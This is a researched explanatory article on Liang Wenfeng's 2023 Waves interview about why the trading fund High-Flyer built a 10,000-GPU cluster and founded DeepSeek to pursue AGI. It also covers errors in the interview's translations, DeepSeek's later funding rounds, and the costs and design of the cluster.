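# Liang Wenfeng's May 2023 interview with 36Kr's Waves on High-Flyer and DeepSeek

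## The interview, its setting and its translations

*The Madness of High-Flyer* (疯狂的幻方) is an interview with the Chinese fund manager Liang Wenfeng (梁文锋) by Yu Lili (于丽丽). It appeared in May 2023 in Waves (暗涌), the business outlet 36Kr's publication on investment and start-ups. Liang ran High-Flyer (幻方), a fund in Hangzhou that trades by computer, and that spring he was setting up DeepSeek (深度求索), a laboratory where he hoped to build AI as capable as a human. Yu asked him why a trading firm would want to do this, why it already owned about 10,000 of the expensive chips needed for the work, and how he chose and managed his researchers.

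Few people outside China noticed the interview at first. In January 2025, DeepSeek's models set off a steep fall in American technology shares, and reporters looking into Liang's aims found that he had given only two long interviews, both to Waves.

A quantitative fund is an investment firm that trades using statistical models and software, whereas an ordinary fund relies on people to pick stocks. Such firms often use machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules, so High-Flyer had AI staff and hardware years before anyone there planned a chatbot. The relevant hardware is the GPU, a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Manufacturers designed GPUs for computer graphics, but the chips also suit the training of neural networks. The GPU discussed in the interview is Nvidia's A100.

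A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. Liang named AGI as DeepSeek's goal, although no one had built it in 2023.

### The fund behind the laboratory

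Liang studied AI at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, and in 2008 he began experimenting with trading alongside fellow students. After graduating, by Yu's account, he shut himself away in a cheap rented flat in Chengdu and tried applying AI to one field after another until it worked in finance. He co-founded High-Flyer in 2015, and the partners incorporated it in 2016. The founders of nearly all of China's leading quantitative funds had worked at American or European hedge funds. Yu calls High-Flyer the one exception, with a local team that taught itself the business.

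High-Flyer grew very fast. Xinmin Weekly (新民周刊, 2025) dates its peak to August 2021, when it managed more than 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) and people in the industry counted it among the "four heavenly kings" of Chinese quantitative trading, with Jiukun, Minghong and Lingjun. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*, a 2024 post from a newsletter on Chinese technology, put the fund at $8 billion, roughly half its peak. Yu's introduction accurately describes High-Flyer as a fund that has reached 100 billion yuan, but a reader could easily mistake that for its size at the time of the interview.

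In 2019 High-Flyer set up a separate AI company, which built two GPU clusters. Fire-Flyer 1 (萤火一号) had 1,100 GPUs and cost about 200 million yuan. Fire-Flyer 2 followed two years later, with about 10,000 A100s, and cost a billion yuan.

### Spring 2023

ChatGPT started a rush in China to build chatbots and the large language models (LLMs) behind them. Baidu presented a chatbot in March 2023 and Alibaba followed in April, while well-known entrepreneurs raised money for new companies to train LLMs from scratch. By May, some of the smaller entrants were changing direction or pulling out because they did not expect to survive against the internet giants. Yu introduces High-Flyer as the most exotic competitor, which seems fair because it had no consumer product or cloud business and its customers were investors.

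High-Flyer announced on 11 April that it was going into large models. It ended its pitch with advice to young filmmakers to be insanely ambitious and insanely sincere, which it credited to the French film director François Truffaut. Cosmia Nebula, who translated the interview into English, could not confirm that Truffaut said it. In May the fund named the new organisation DeepSeek. China Newsweek's (中国新闻周刊) *再次炸场，梁文锋的克制与代价* (2026) dates the company's legal registration to July 2023.

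At the time of the interview, DeepSeek had a name and a first team, some of it on loan from High-Flyer, but it was not yet a legal entity and had released no model. Everything Liang told Yu about the laboratory was therefore a statement of intent. His comments about High-Flyer, its chips and how it was run are easier to check because they describe things he had already done.

### What Waves published

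Yu wrote the piece and Liu Jing (刘旌) edited it. Its long introduction draws partly on unnamed people in the industry, including the founder of a rival fund, who says High-Flyer has always gone its own way. About forty questions and answers follow, in four parts. The first covers research and the decision to build AGI, and the second covers the GPUs and their cost. The third is about innovation inside a company, mostly hiring and management. The last and shortest is about "madness" and whether people can sustain that kind of devotion for long.

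Waves billed the interview as Liang's first in public after more than a decade in business. Yu is clearly taken with him, but she keeps returning to the subject of money. She asks who pays for the research, how a fund can stay in a field that is so expensive to enter, how fast GPUs lose value, and whether the whole thing is a publicity stunt for the trading business. Most of the lines that people quoted later are replies to these questions. For example, he compared the GPUs to a family's piano when she told him that he was burning money.

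Sources date the interview to either 23 or 24 May 2023. The copy that Nebula translated is stamped 22:50 on 23 May, but that time is almost certainly not Chinese time. The same copy puts Liang's second interview at 02:01 on 17 July 2024, while another English version, Yu's *Unveiling DeepSeek* (2024), gives 09:01 that day. Adding the same seven hours to the 2023 stamp gives 05:50 on 24 May, so 24 May is the better date for publication in China.

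Two things affect how far to trust Liang's answers. He was still recruiting, and he told Yu that he was talking to possible funders, so he had good reason to make DeepSeek sound like a home for idealists. On the other hand, founders interviewed after a success tend to claim that they planned it all along, and in May 2023 Liang had no success with language models to explain.

### How foreign readers found it

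English translations for people who already followed the subject existed before the crash. In November 2024, ChinaTalk published an annotated translation of the second Waves interview, which introduced DeepSeek as a low-profile lab worth watching. The newsletter published the 2023 interview in December. Nebula translated both for LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in AI research.

DeepSeek released its V3 model at the end of December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and published the weights (the trained model's parameters) so that anyone could run or adapt it. WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* reported that, according to DeepSeek's own paper, R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and reasoning tests. DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT to become the most popular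 free download in Apple's store.

Shares in chip makers and power companies fell on Monday 27 January. Investors had bought them on the theory that AI would need ever more chips and electricity, and a cheap Chinese model cast doubt on that theory. Nvidia lost about 17% of its value, close to $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company in US market history. Constellation Energy, an electricity producer that had gained from the building of data centres, fell 20%, Fortune (2025) reported that day.

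Liang was now famous, but very little information about him was available. Two days after the fall, Fortune described him as relatively unknown until the previous week. Neither High-Flyer nor DeepSeek had immediately responded to Fortune's interview requests, so the magazine relied on a business partner's memories of Liang, taken from the Financial Times, and quotations from the July 2024 Waves interview, republished by a site called the China Academy. WIRED also used the 2023 interview, for Liang's answer about the lack of a commercial reason and his remarks on young graduates.

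As the quotations spread, so did a view of Liang's motives. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: what it means and what happens next*, Jordan Schneider compared him with the early Sam Altman of OpenAI, as a young chief executive who acts out of goodness of heart, curiosity and a very long view of how the work will pay off. Schneider recalled that when a journalist asked Altman in 2019 how OpenAI would make money, he more or less replied that he had no idea. The comparison is fair, but foreign commentators could hardly have learned about Liang's motives from anyone but Liang, through two conversations with the same journalist.

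Liang has given no press interviews since early 2025, according to China Newsweek. Yao Yun (姚赟, 2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, calls the two Waves interviews the most complete public text for understanding him. The columnist She Zongming writes in 数字力场's *梁文锋的8个“不”和1个“要”* (2026) that anyone curious about Liang's thinking had been forced to go over a two-year-old interview again and again.

### Where the English goes astray

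Small translation errors matter more than usual here because so much depends on a few words. Nebula's English version is the most convenient, since it has both interviews on one page, and it is mostly accurate. Its figures for how Liang's stock of GPUs grew from a single card match the Chinese passage that Yao quotes, but there are problems in other parts of the translation.

The title, 疯狂的幻方, literally means "Crazy High-Flyer". Its adjective, 疯狂 (*fēngkuáng*), is an everyday word that covers "crazy", "wild" and "frantic". "The Madness of High-Flyer" sounds graver, more like a diagnosis. "Frenzy", another possible rendering, would be worse, because it suggests a firm caught up in a general rush, and Yu's point is that High-Flyer was acting alone. The word also appears twice in the supposed Truffaut line, and the last part of the interview takes it up as a theme. English readers get "madness"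 in one place and "insanely" in another, so they may not see that Yu built her article around one word, which High-Flyer had chosen for itself.

A more serious problem is that Nebula's English probably gives two sums in yuan that should be in dollars. In it, Yu writes that a company needs 50 million yuan, then about $7 million, to start on a large model and about 10 million yuan for each training run. Yet Yu later tells Liang that nobody can enter the field for less than $300 million, some forty times as much, and Fire-Flyer 2 alone had cost High-Flyer a billion yuan. If 50 million yuan had been enough, a rich fund's entry would have been unremarkable and small companies would have had no reason to drop out. In dollars, the figures fit the rest of the article, with $50 million needed to start and several times that to stay in.

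Nebula's English translation makes a similar error about the drone maker DJI. Yu says that a friend once tried to recruit Liang to build flying machines in a poor part of Shenzhen, and that the friend went on to found DJI, which the translation calls "a $100 million company". DJI is the world's largest maker of consumer drones and is worth many times that. Chinese writes a hundred million as 亿 and a hundred billion as 千亿, "a thousand hundred-millions", so a translator who missed the first character of 千亿 would get exactly $100 million. A hundred billion dollars would be a high figure for DJI, but anecdotes of this kind tend to exaggerate. Both figures should be checked against the Chinese before they are used in an argument about what AI cost in 2023.

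Other differences are subtler. In the Chinese text printed by Xinmin Weekly, Liang says he probably could not find a commercial reason, because it is 划不来, roughly "not worth the outlay". Nebula translates this as "it's not profitable", which is a little stronger, since an investment can make a profit and still be a poor use of money. Liang then says that OpenAI's first backers *surely* (一定) were not thinking about how much they would get back. The English translation omits "surely", so his guess about their motives reads as a fact.

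Nebula's translation also shows signs of being an unfinished draft. Yu asks Liang twice in a row, in slightly different words, whether he will go abroad to recruit, but the Chinese text of that passage, which Nebula left at the end of the translation, has the question only once. In an answer about cloud companies, Nebula added half a sentence in square brackets to clarify the timing. Anyone who quotes that answer should keep the brackets. The translation calls the interviewer "DarkWaves" throughout, a literal reading of 暗涌, so readers may not realise that this is the Waves that Fortune cites.

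### Two later records

The 2023 interview consists largely of intentions, so Liang's later remarks on the same subjects are useful. The 2024 interview is the better of the two documents that exist. Yu and Liu again wrote and edited it for Waves, which published it on 17 July 2024, two months after the DeepSeek-V2 model had started a price war among Chinese AI companies. In it, Liang returns to funding, open publication and running a research team, now with a successful model to point to. He says that DeepSeek's difficulty is the American embargo on advanced chips and has never been money.

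The other record, the 2026 investor transcript, is a 42-page PDF that began circulating in the Chinese technology industry on the night of 22 July 2026. Its heading describes it as a transcript of a recording of Liang's meeting with investors, and notes in the file date the recording to 20 May and give its length as about three hours and 44 minutes. DeepSeek was then raising outside money for the first time. According to the notes, speech-recognition software produced the text, an AI system tidied it without marking who was speaking, and names and numbers may contain mistakes. Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), published it with a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it and that the editors had not obtained the audio. Yao searched for the recording inside and outside China but did not find it.

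There is some evidence that the leak is genuine. Li Lei and Wen Menghua (李蕾 and 温梦华, 2026) report in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek told them the meeting took place in May and the contents were genuine. DeepSeek had not answered their questions when they published. Yao also points to a Bloomberg Law report of 22 May, two months before the leak, in which anonymous sources described Liang restating his commitment to AGI and open source to investors. A forger who had read that report would still have had to invent some 34,000 characters of detail and get an investor to vouch for them.

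Many Chinese readers were instead convinced because the PDF sounded like Liang. Yao is right to be wary of this. The two Waves interviews are public, people who follow DeepSeek know how Liang talks, and by 2026 a language model could have produced pages in the same manner. The investor's word is stronger evidence. It makes it likely that Liang said these things in substance, but it does not confirm each phrase and figure. Most people have not read the PDF itself. Tencent Tech's (腾讯科技) *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切* rearranges it by theme into 118 lightly edited remarks. The English version from the newsletter Sinocism is several steps removed from what Liang said, because it is a translation by the AI model Claude, corrected by a human editor, of an article by 硅基观察Pro (2026).

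## Why a trading fund set out to build AGI, and who would pay

Yu first asked why a quantitative fund would want to train large models. Liang replied that the project had no direct connection with finance, which was why it had its own company. Finance had been a hard problem for his AI staff, he said, and AGI was probably one of the hardest they could attempt next, so they were asking how to do it rather than why.

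That explains why the idea attracted them, but many hard problems would be a bad use of a fund's money. To justify the investment, Liang also had to believe that AGI was within reach and that a newcomer had some chance against OpenAI and the Chinese internet companies. He gives his reasons for both beliefs throughout the first part of the interview.

### The case for starting with language models

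Liang said that LLMs were probably a necessary step towards AGI and already showed early signs of it. DeepSeek would start with them and add vision later. Calling LLMs a necessary step is a cautious claim, since many other steps may follow, and the failings of any particular chatbot are not evidence against it.

When Yu asked why he wanted to do research, Liang said that, taking a longer view, DeepSeek hoped to test a conjecture that human intelligence may in essence be language. "You think you're thinking, but you're actually weaving language in your head," he said. If so, human-like AGI might come out of a language model. At the end of the interview, he said he was most excited to find out whether the conjecture was true.

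Liang thought that no company could quickly build a technical lead big enough to crush its rivals. OpenAI had shown the way and the methods were in published papers and code, so he expected both big companies and start-ups to have their own LLMs by 2024 at the latest. He was right, and by July 2024 Yu counted seven Chinese start-ups with large models, including DeepSeek, whose V2 had started the price war.

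The same reasoning applies to DeepSeek's own lead. Song Sihang (宋思杭, 2026), in *压力给到梁文锋一边了*, a Huxiu article about the pressure on Liang, compares two rankings by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In January 2025, R1 came second with 89 points, one behind OpenAI's o1. In October 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash came fourteenth. The comparison is a little unfair, because Flash is not the flagship and DeepSeek had not yet replaced its spring flagship. Still, DeepSeek had lost its early advantage in under two years. Liang has kept to his view. According to the 2026 investor transcript, he expects rival models to end up differing in little besides cost, timing and user experience.

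If no company can hold a technical lead, none can charge much for having one. The premise that made it possible for DeepSeek to compete therefore also made competing a worse investment, a problem Yu did not take up.

### Is thought made of language?

Neuroscientists have good evidence against the conjecture as Liang put it. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson present this evidence in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, a 2024 review in Nature. Brain scans show a network of areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that is highly active when people read, listen or speak, but largely inactive when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or work out what someone else believes. If thinking were weaving language, those areas should be active during all of these tasks.

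Brain damage provides a stronger test, because it can show what people manage without language. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury. The men could not reliably tell a sentence about a man killing a lion from one about a lion killing a man. Yet they could correctly solve both 5 minus 2 and 2 minus 5, which also differ only in order.

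The evidence leaves room for part of Liang's view. These men had learned arithmetic decades earlier with the help of language, and it is much harder to say what a person who never had language could think. Fedorenko and her co-authors also accept that language lets people pass on knowledge that no individual could work out alone. But this makes language a way of acquiring and sharing thoughts, whereas Liang had suggested that thoughts consist of language.

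DeepSeek's plan to reach AGI through LLMs could work even if Liang was wrong about the brain. People write down much of what they think, and a model that learns to predict their writing may have to learn some of the reasoning behind it.

His 2026 roadmap is easier to defend. In transcript extracts printed by Jiemian News (界面新闻, 2026) in *DeepSeek融资会议实录*, he describes progress as a staircase. The 2025 step was chain of thought, R1's method of reasoning in writing, and the 2026 step was agents, models that use tools to carry out long tasks. Each step builds on the one before, and all of them depend on the language model.

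In the fuller transcript, Liang says that chain of thought took models past the best humans at olympiad mathematics and programming, then reached its limit without producing AGI. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that thinking is weaving language, because models had become extremely good at reasoning in words and, by his own account, still lacked something important.

Liang thinks the missing ability is continual learning. After a new employee has spent two months getting to know a company, a manager can say "ask Xiao Wang to come over" and expect it to happen. But someone has to explain to an AI model who Xiao Wang is, what his job is and where to find him. Nobody can explain all the background a job requires this way, so the model cannot replace the employee. Liang told the investors that nobody had yet found a working method for continual learning.

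Liang expects models to achieve continual learning first and then develop their own successors. He calls this a singularity out of habit but thinks it will be gradual. He puts robots last because an AI able to do research could do most of the work of designing them. Building them first would be hard work, and he prefers the easier route.

One investor objected that humans have had language for perhaps 100,000 years, after billions of years of evolution without it, and asked whether AI would eventually have to deal with the physical world. Liang agreed that robots were unavoidable, because people need food, housing and care more than they need computers. That explains why there would be demand for robots, but it doesn't answer the question about intelligence. He treated vision, like search, as a useful component, not intelligence itself. So he still put language first, but did not repeat the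 claim that thought is made of it.

### Copying and research

Liang told Yu that DeepSeek would replicate GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, while also studying what was not yet understood about it. He said replication alone was cheap, because a company could start from public papers and open code and train a model in a few attempts, or just adjust an existing one. Research needed more computing power and more skilled people, because it meant running many experiments and comparing the results.

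Liang gave a good example of the difference in the 2024 interview. Most Chinese companies were building on the design of Llama, Meta's openly available model, which he thought reasonable if they only wanted a product quickly. But a company that copied would inherit the gap between Chinese models and the world's best. He estimated that weaker designs and training doubled the computing power Chinese models needed, and that needing twice the data doubled it again, to four times as much.

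DeepSeek redesigned the part of the model that keeps track of earlier text. According to Yu, this cut the memory needed to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount, and V2 cost about a seventieth as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The research was expensive, but it made the model cheaper to use. Liang had not mentioned this benefit when Yu pressed him on cost in 2023.

Liang has since qualified the idea that research always costs more. In the investor transcript, he says that efficiency experiments and training large models use up chips, but the search for continual learning mostly needs ideas. DeepSeek's staff call this search drawing lottery tickets (摸奖), because anyone can try and nobody knows who will win.

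### "No commercial reason"

Yu told Liang that it was crazy for a company to enter a research field with no limit on spending. Liang conceded that he probably could not find a commercial reason, because basic research gives a low return. He guessed that OpenAI's first backers had not thought about their return. That is right about the donors who funded it as a non-profit in 2015, since they could not have earned anything, but wrong about those who invested from 2019, when OpenAI created a company that could pay its first investors up to a hundred times their money.

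Liang did have a rough idea of a business. In the same part of the interview, he said DeepSeek could publish most of its results while also pursuing commercialisation, so that even a small app could use large models cheaply and a few companies would not monopolise them. His admission is best read as meaning that he could not justify the expected return, not that he never intended to charge anyone.

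By 2026 he was arguing almost the opposite. He told investors he had no doubt that AGI would have enormous commercial value, and said AI might eventually account for a tenth of human GDP. Feng (2026), in *Low profile, high AI ambition*, notes that he often returned to the word "restraint", which he presented as a strategy. He argued that a company that wants 5% of the world's income will lose to one that will accept 1%, which will in turn lose to one content with 0.1%, and so on until a company accepts too little to survive. This assumes that customers can switch easily and that the company asking for less can match its rival's models.

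### Was it publicity for the fund?

Yu also raised the suspicion that a quantitative fund talks about AI to attract attention to its real business. Liang answered that the fund was no longer raising much new money from outside.

After High-Flyer announced the new laboratory in April 2023, people speculated online that the firm would use AGI to trade shares and that its fund managers would soon be out of work. *Chinese Quant Hedge Fund High-Flyer Won't Use AGI to Trade Stocks* (Xu, 2023) quotes a post by the managing director, Lu Zhengzhe, who insisted that the firm would not use AGI to trade and that AGI was "much more useful and valuable" than that. Lu's denial concerns the purpose of the research, so it does not rule out a publicity motive.

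The fund's recent history makes the suspicion understandable. High-Flyer apologised to its investors for heavy losses at the end of 2021, and Xu reports that by April 2023 it managed a little over 60 billion yuan, down from a peak of more than 100 billion. Liang's reply does not address the possibility that a fund whose assets have fallen by about 40% may want good publicity to keep its existing clients, even if it is not looking for new ones.

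The money High-Flyer had already spent is the better answer to the suspicion that it wanted attention. It had paid for its large GPU cluster two years earlier, before ChatGPT made AI fashionable, and an announcement would have been a far cheaper way to get publicity. It is also doubtful that the publicity helped, since investors who had just lost money could reasonably have worried that their managers were distracted.

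### Who paid

In 2023 Liang named High-Flyer as "one of" DeepSeek's funders and said the firm had an adequate research budget. High-Flyer also gave hundreds of millions of yuan a year to charity, and he said it could redirect some of this if necessary.

Yu doubted that this would be enough, since entry alone cost $300 million, or about 2 billion yuan. At an assumed fee of 1% a year, a fund of 60 billion yuan would collect 600 million yuan, plus a share of any profits. Liang said that with its computing power and engineers, DeepSeek already had half of what it needed to enter the field. That was about right, since the cluster had cost a billion yuan.

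He was looking for the other half. He had talked to venture capital firms and thought it would be hard to raise money from them. He found that they worried about research because they wanted products early, so that they could get their money out through a sale or stock-market listing. In 2024 he said that DeepSeek had no plan to raise money in the short term. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that all of DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer until 2026.

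The first outside funding round closed in June 2026. Jiemian News puts the total at over 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion. Liang put in about 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com and two investment firms contributed 3 billion each, and two smaller investors 1.5 billion each. Guiji Guancha Pro (2026) also lists 1 billion from a state AI fund, bringing the sum to 51 billion. 36Kr's English page on the round gives figures ten times too high.

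Liang was the largest investor in DeepSeek's funding round, which is unusual for a founder. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that he invested his own money and led the round to keep control of the company's direction. Since he made his fortune in trading, High-Flyer was presumably still paying for much of DeepSeek indirectly.

Liang wanted the money partly to keep his staff, through share options, and partly for chips. He told investors he would be delighted to spend it all within six months if he could find enough chips at a sensible price. In 2024 he had said that money was never the problem. Now he said DeepSeek was short of computing power because China could not buy enough chips and its companies invested much less than American ones.

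A second round followed within months. IT Home (IT之家, 2026), in *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地*, cites reports that it raised between 100 and 105.5 billion yuan. The 31 new investors hold their shares through a partnership controlled by a company that is 99% owned by Liang, who keeps about 67% of DeepSeek. Kong Yuexin (孔月昕, 2026) reports in *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑* that DeepSeek has been preparing to list in Shanghai in 2027. A listing would give the investors the exit that Liang could not offer in 2023, though they would have had little say in the research.

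### Which commitments lasted

Liang was looking for funders in 2023, and in 2024 he ruled out fundraising only for the short term. The first round was therefore a less abrupt change than Guiji Guancha Pro suggests when it describes the round as breaking his principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization". It ended three years of relying on High-Flyer's money, which he never promised Yu would be permanent.

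He was firmer about products. He said in 2023 that DeepSeek would do research and exploration, and would not build applications or industry-specific models. DeepSeek has largely kept to this on industry-specific models, and he told investors in 2026 that agents for finance or medicine were a low priority. But it did build applications. It has a chatbot and Harness, a tool for running its models as agents. Song reports that Harness had 1.54 million users on a single day in November 2026, and that DeepSeek began charging developers separately for services such as search and speech later that month.

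Liang had not ruled out applications. He said in 2023 that DeepSeek would not turn to them "prematurely" and in 2024 that it could make them if needed. He now describes products as by-products of the work on AGI. Kong partly supports this description, finding that DeepSeek still sold no consumer subscriptions and earned its money from the API, the interface through which other software uses its models. But one of these by-products is an application with more than a million daily users.

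Kong reports that DeepSeek's annualised revenue doubled to $1 billion in about three months. Liang had told investors in May that about that much revenue would roughly cover all of the company's costs, but he has since raised much more money to spend.

The promise to share results has held up best. In 2023 Liang said DeepSeek would share "most" of its results, and in 2024 he said it would not go closed-source. He explained to investors why sharing costs DeepSeek so little. It sets its API prices so that new equipment pays for itself in ten months, which means a machine that lasts five years earns six times its price. Other companies can download the same model, but they run it less efficiently and cannot profitably undercut DeepSeek at those prices. They could if he set prices to earn a hundred times the cost.

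On this account, DeepSeek can afford to give away its models because it keeps an advantage in running them. But in October 2026 it gave away part of that advantage too, by publishing DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models efficiently for large numbers of users. That is better evidence of Liang's sincerity than anything he told Yu. He was slightly less definite about the future, telling investors that DeepSeek's strongest models would "probably" be open too.

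### No mention of safety

Neither Liang nor Yu raises the possibility that AGI could be dangerous. Many of Yu's questions are sceptical, but her doubts are all about money, staff or competition. The subject was already well known. An open letter in March 2023 had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and about a week after the interview hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the Chinese scientists Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin.

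Liang argues that publishing models stops a few companies from monopolising them. His case for openness is incomplete because Yu did not ask him about the usual objection, though he may well have an answer. The objection is that nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, even if people find a way to do serious harm with them, and it gets stronger as models approach the AGI Liang wants to build.

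The same gap is harder to overlook in the 2026 transcript. Liang describes AI that designs its own successors as a goal and a way to save labour, and neither he nor the investors ask how people would keep control of it. He says he acts out of great goodwill towards the world. He treats hallucination, where a model makes things up, as a product problem that better training can reduce. The biggest risk he sees for DeepSeek is that his staff might leave.

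## Why the fund owned 10,000 GPUs

Yu credited High-Flyer with foresight for stockpiling 10,000 GPUs in 2021, before ChatGPT made them scarce. Liang replied that the firm had built up its stock gradually, from one GPU to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. It kept the first few hundred in a commercial data centre and built its own server room when the data centre could no longer meet its needs.

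High-Flyer's stock of GPUs grew faster at the end than "gradually" suggests. It grew tenfold from 2015 to 2019 and tenfold again by 2021. According to a Caijing report that Yu cites, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs by the time of the interview, and all of them except High-Flyer were large corporations.

Fire-Flyer 1 cost about 182,000 yuan per GPU (200 million yuan for 1,100), and Fire-Flyer 2 about 100,000 yuan, or $15,000 (a billion yuan for 10,000). These figures include each GPU's share of the servers and other equipment. The fall of nearly half in two years may not be real, because the 200 million yuan may include software. In a June 2020 interview, translated in Pekingnology's *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020*, the fund's chief executive, Lu Zhengzhe, said that High-Flyer had invested nearly 200 million yuan in hardware and software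 over three years, just over half of it in hardware. If Yu's 200 million is the same money, the hardware in Fire-Flyer 1 cost only about 90,000 yuan per GPU, and Fire-Flyer 2 was no cheaper.

### Curiosity and the piano

Liang said High-Flyer bought the GPUs mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do, not for the secret business reason many people imagined. He said ChatGPT had drawn outsiders' attention to AI, but the shock for people in the field was AlexNet, a neural network that in 2012 recognised objects in photographs with far fewer errors than its rivals. Techniques had kept changing since then, but progress always required models, data and computing power. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, he thought it was clear that the next advances would need a great deal of computing power. Most people still did not understand this when High-Flyer invested in Fire-Flyer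 2 in 2021.

He also gave a less lofty reason, which is that researchers who have run a small experiment always want to run a bigger one.

When Yu said that this burned money, Liang compared it to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people eager to play. High-Flyer had the money. A 1% management fee on the 100 billion yuan it managed at its 2021 peak would have paid for Fire-Flyer 2 in a year, and Lu had said that the firm put about 70% of its annual revenue back into research and development.

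There is also some evidence that researchers were eager to use the GPUs. An, Bi and colleagues (2024) describe the cluster in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, a technical paper that lists Liang among its many authors. They say their scheduling software allows 99% utilisation by pausing one researcher's job to make room for another's and resuming it later. Unlike a family buying a piano, though, High-Flyer also had a commercial use for its GPUs, in its trading business.

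Liang also distinguished believers in AI from speculators by how they got their GPUs. Believers were there before the boom and would be there after it, he said, so they were more likely to buy cards in bulk or sign a long contract with a cloud company than to rent for a short time. High-Flyer passes this test easily, but the test mostly measures who has money. A poor start-up cannot buy in bulk however strongly it believes in AI, while a speculator who expects GPU prices to rise would. Buying can also make ordinary business sense, since An and colleagues point out that renting from a cloud company for about two years can cost as much as buying a whole cluster.

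### What the GPUs cost to keep

Yu told Liang that GPUs usually lose 20% of their value a year. For Fire-Flyer 2 that would be 200 million yuan annually. Liang had not worked it out exactly but thought the loss was smaller. He said Nvidia's cards were "hard currency" and that High-Flyer had sold its old ones second-hand for good prices.

He put electricity and maintenance at about 1% of the hardware's cost per year, or 10 million yuan for Fire-Flyer 2. This looks too low. An and colleagues report that the cluster draws just over 3 megawatts, or about 26 million kilowatt-hours a year. At 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a fairly ordinary industrial price in China, the electricity alone would cost 16 million yuan. Cooling and repairs would push the total to 2% or more. His point still holds, because even 3% would be small next to Yu's 20%. Staff were a bigger expense, and he didn't play it down.

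The dispute over depreciation therefore matters much more. In the copy of the 2026 investor transcript on the Chinese financial site Gelonghui, Liang advises an investor to write off Nvidia's cards over about five years, which is the 20% a year he had disputed. He suggests three years at most for Huawei's chips, because they are already two years behind when they go on sale and will soon use too much electricity to be worth running.

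The A100 has since lost value more slowly than Liang's own rule implied. Wallstreetcn's *A belated slap in the face is still a slap* (2026) reports that the American cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts to rent out A100s at attractive prices until 2029. The investor Michael Burry had argued that such chips were useful for only two or three years. A card bought in 2021 and still earning rent in 2029 would have lost about 12% of its cost a year on average, so Liang's first answer was probably right. Nobody could have known this in 2023, because it depended on demand for computing power continuing to exceed supply.

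### "A few cards"

Liang told Yu that a few GPUs would be enough if High-Flyer did nothing but quantitative investing. Many people had assumed that the firm built the cluster to predict share prices.

Lu had given a very different account three years earlier. He said general-purpose computers had been enough while the fund's trading models were simple, but that the models had become more complex and needed exponentially more computing power. High-Flyer built its first GPU cluster to train them and quickly began using it to test new strategies. Lu expected the cluster to help the fund process more information in real time and trade more often.

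Lu had reason to make the cluster sound essential because he was explaining why his fund was better than its competitors, although he admitted that the cluster's effect was not yet visible in the fund's returns. Liang had reason to play down trading's need for GPUs because he was recruiting researchers, who might not want to join a trading desk's side project. They were also talking about different machines. High-Flyer had about 1,100 GPUs in Fire-Flyer 1 when Lu spoke and roughly ten times as many by 2023. Liang may well be right that trading did not need 10,000 GPUs, but it had used many more than a few.

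Liang's description of the other research does little to support his case. He said High-Flyer wanted to know what kind of model could describe the entire financial market and whether there was a more concise way to express it. He added that such models might apply more broadly, but a trading firm would pay for that research even if nobody there cared about AGI.

### Designed for smaller models

Lu talked about models for picking stocks in his interview, which appeared less than two weeks after OpenAI published GPT-3. Fire-Flyer 2 is better evidence of what High-Flyer expected, because its 2021 design suited some kinds of AI much better than others.

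The most important choice was how to connect the GPUs. High-Flyer used PCIe slots, the standard slots for plugging cards into an ordinary computer. Eight GPUs in PCIe slots can work on the same problem, but in High-Flyer's servers, data moving between them had to pass through the main processor. Nvidia's own server, the DGX-A100, joins its eight A100s directly through NVLink, a connection roughly ten times as fast as a PCIe slot. Each DGX also has nine network cards for exchanging data with other machines, while each of High-Flyer's servers had one.

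High-Flyer chose PCIe, and An and colleagues compare the result with a DGX cluster of the same size:

| | Fire-Flyer 2 | DGX-A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per GPU | 83% | 100% |
| Price per server | 60% | 100% |
| Power per server | 2,500 watts | 4,200 watts |
| Network switches | 122 | 1,320 |
| Relative cost of servers | 11,250 | 19,000 |
| Relative cost of network | 350 | 4,000 |
| Relative total cost | 11,600 | 23,000 |

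High-Flyer paid half as much for about four-fifths of the speed. The speed in the table comes from a test of matrix multiplication, the basic arithmetic of neural networks. Each GPU can do that on its own, so the test does not measure how well the GPUs exchange data, which is where High-Flyer had saved its money.

This hardly mattered for most models of the time. An and colleagues explain that popular image and language models then had fewer than a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. A model of that size fits on one GPU, so every GPU can keep a complete copy and train it on a different part of the data. After each step, the GPUs only have to combine their corrections. High-Flyer wrote its own software for this, which added up the corrections on the main processors and ran faster on its servers than Nvidia's equivalent.

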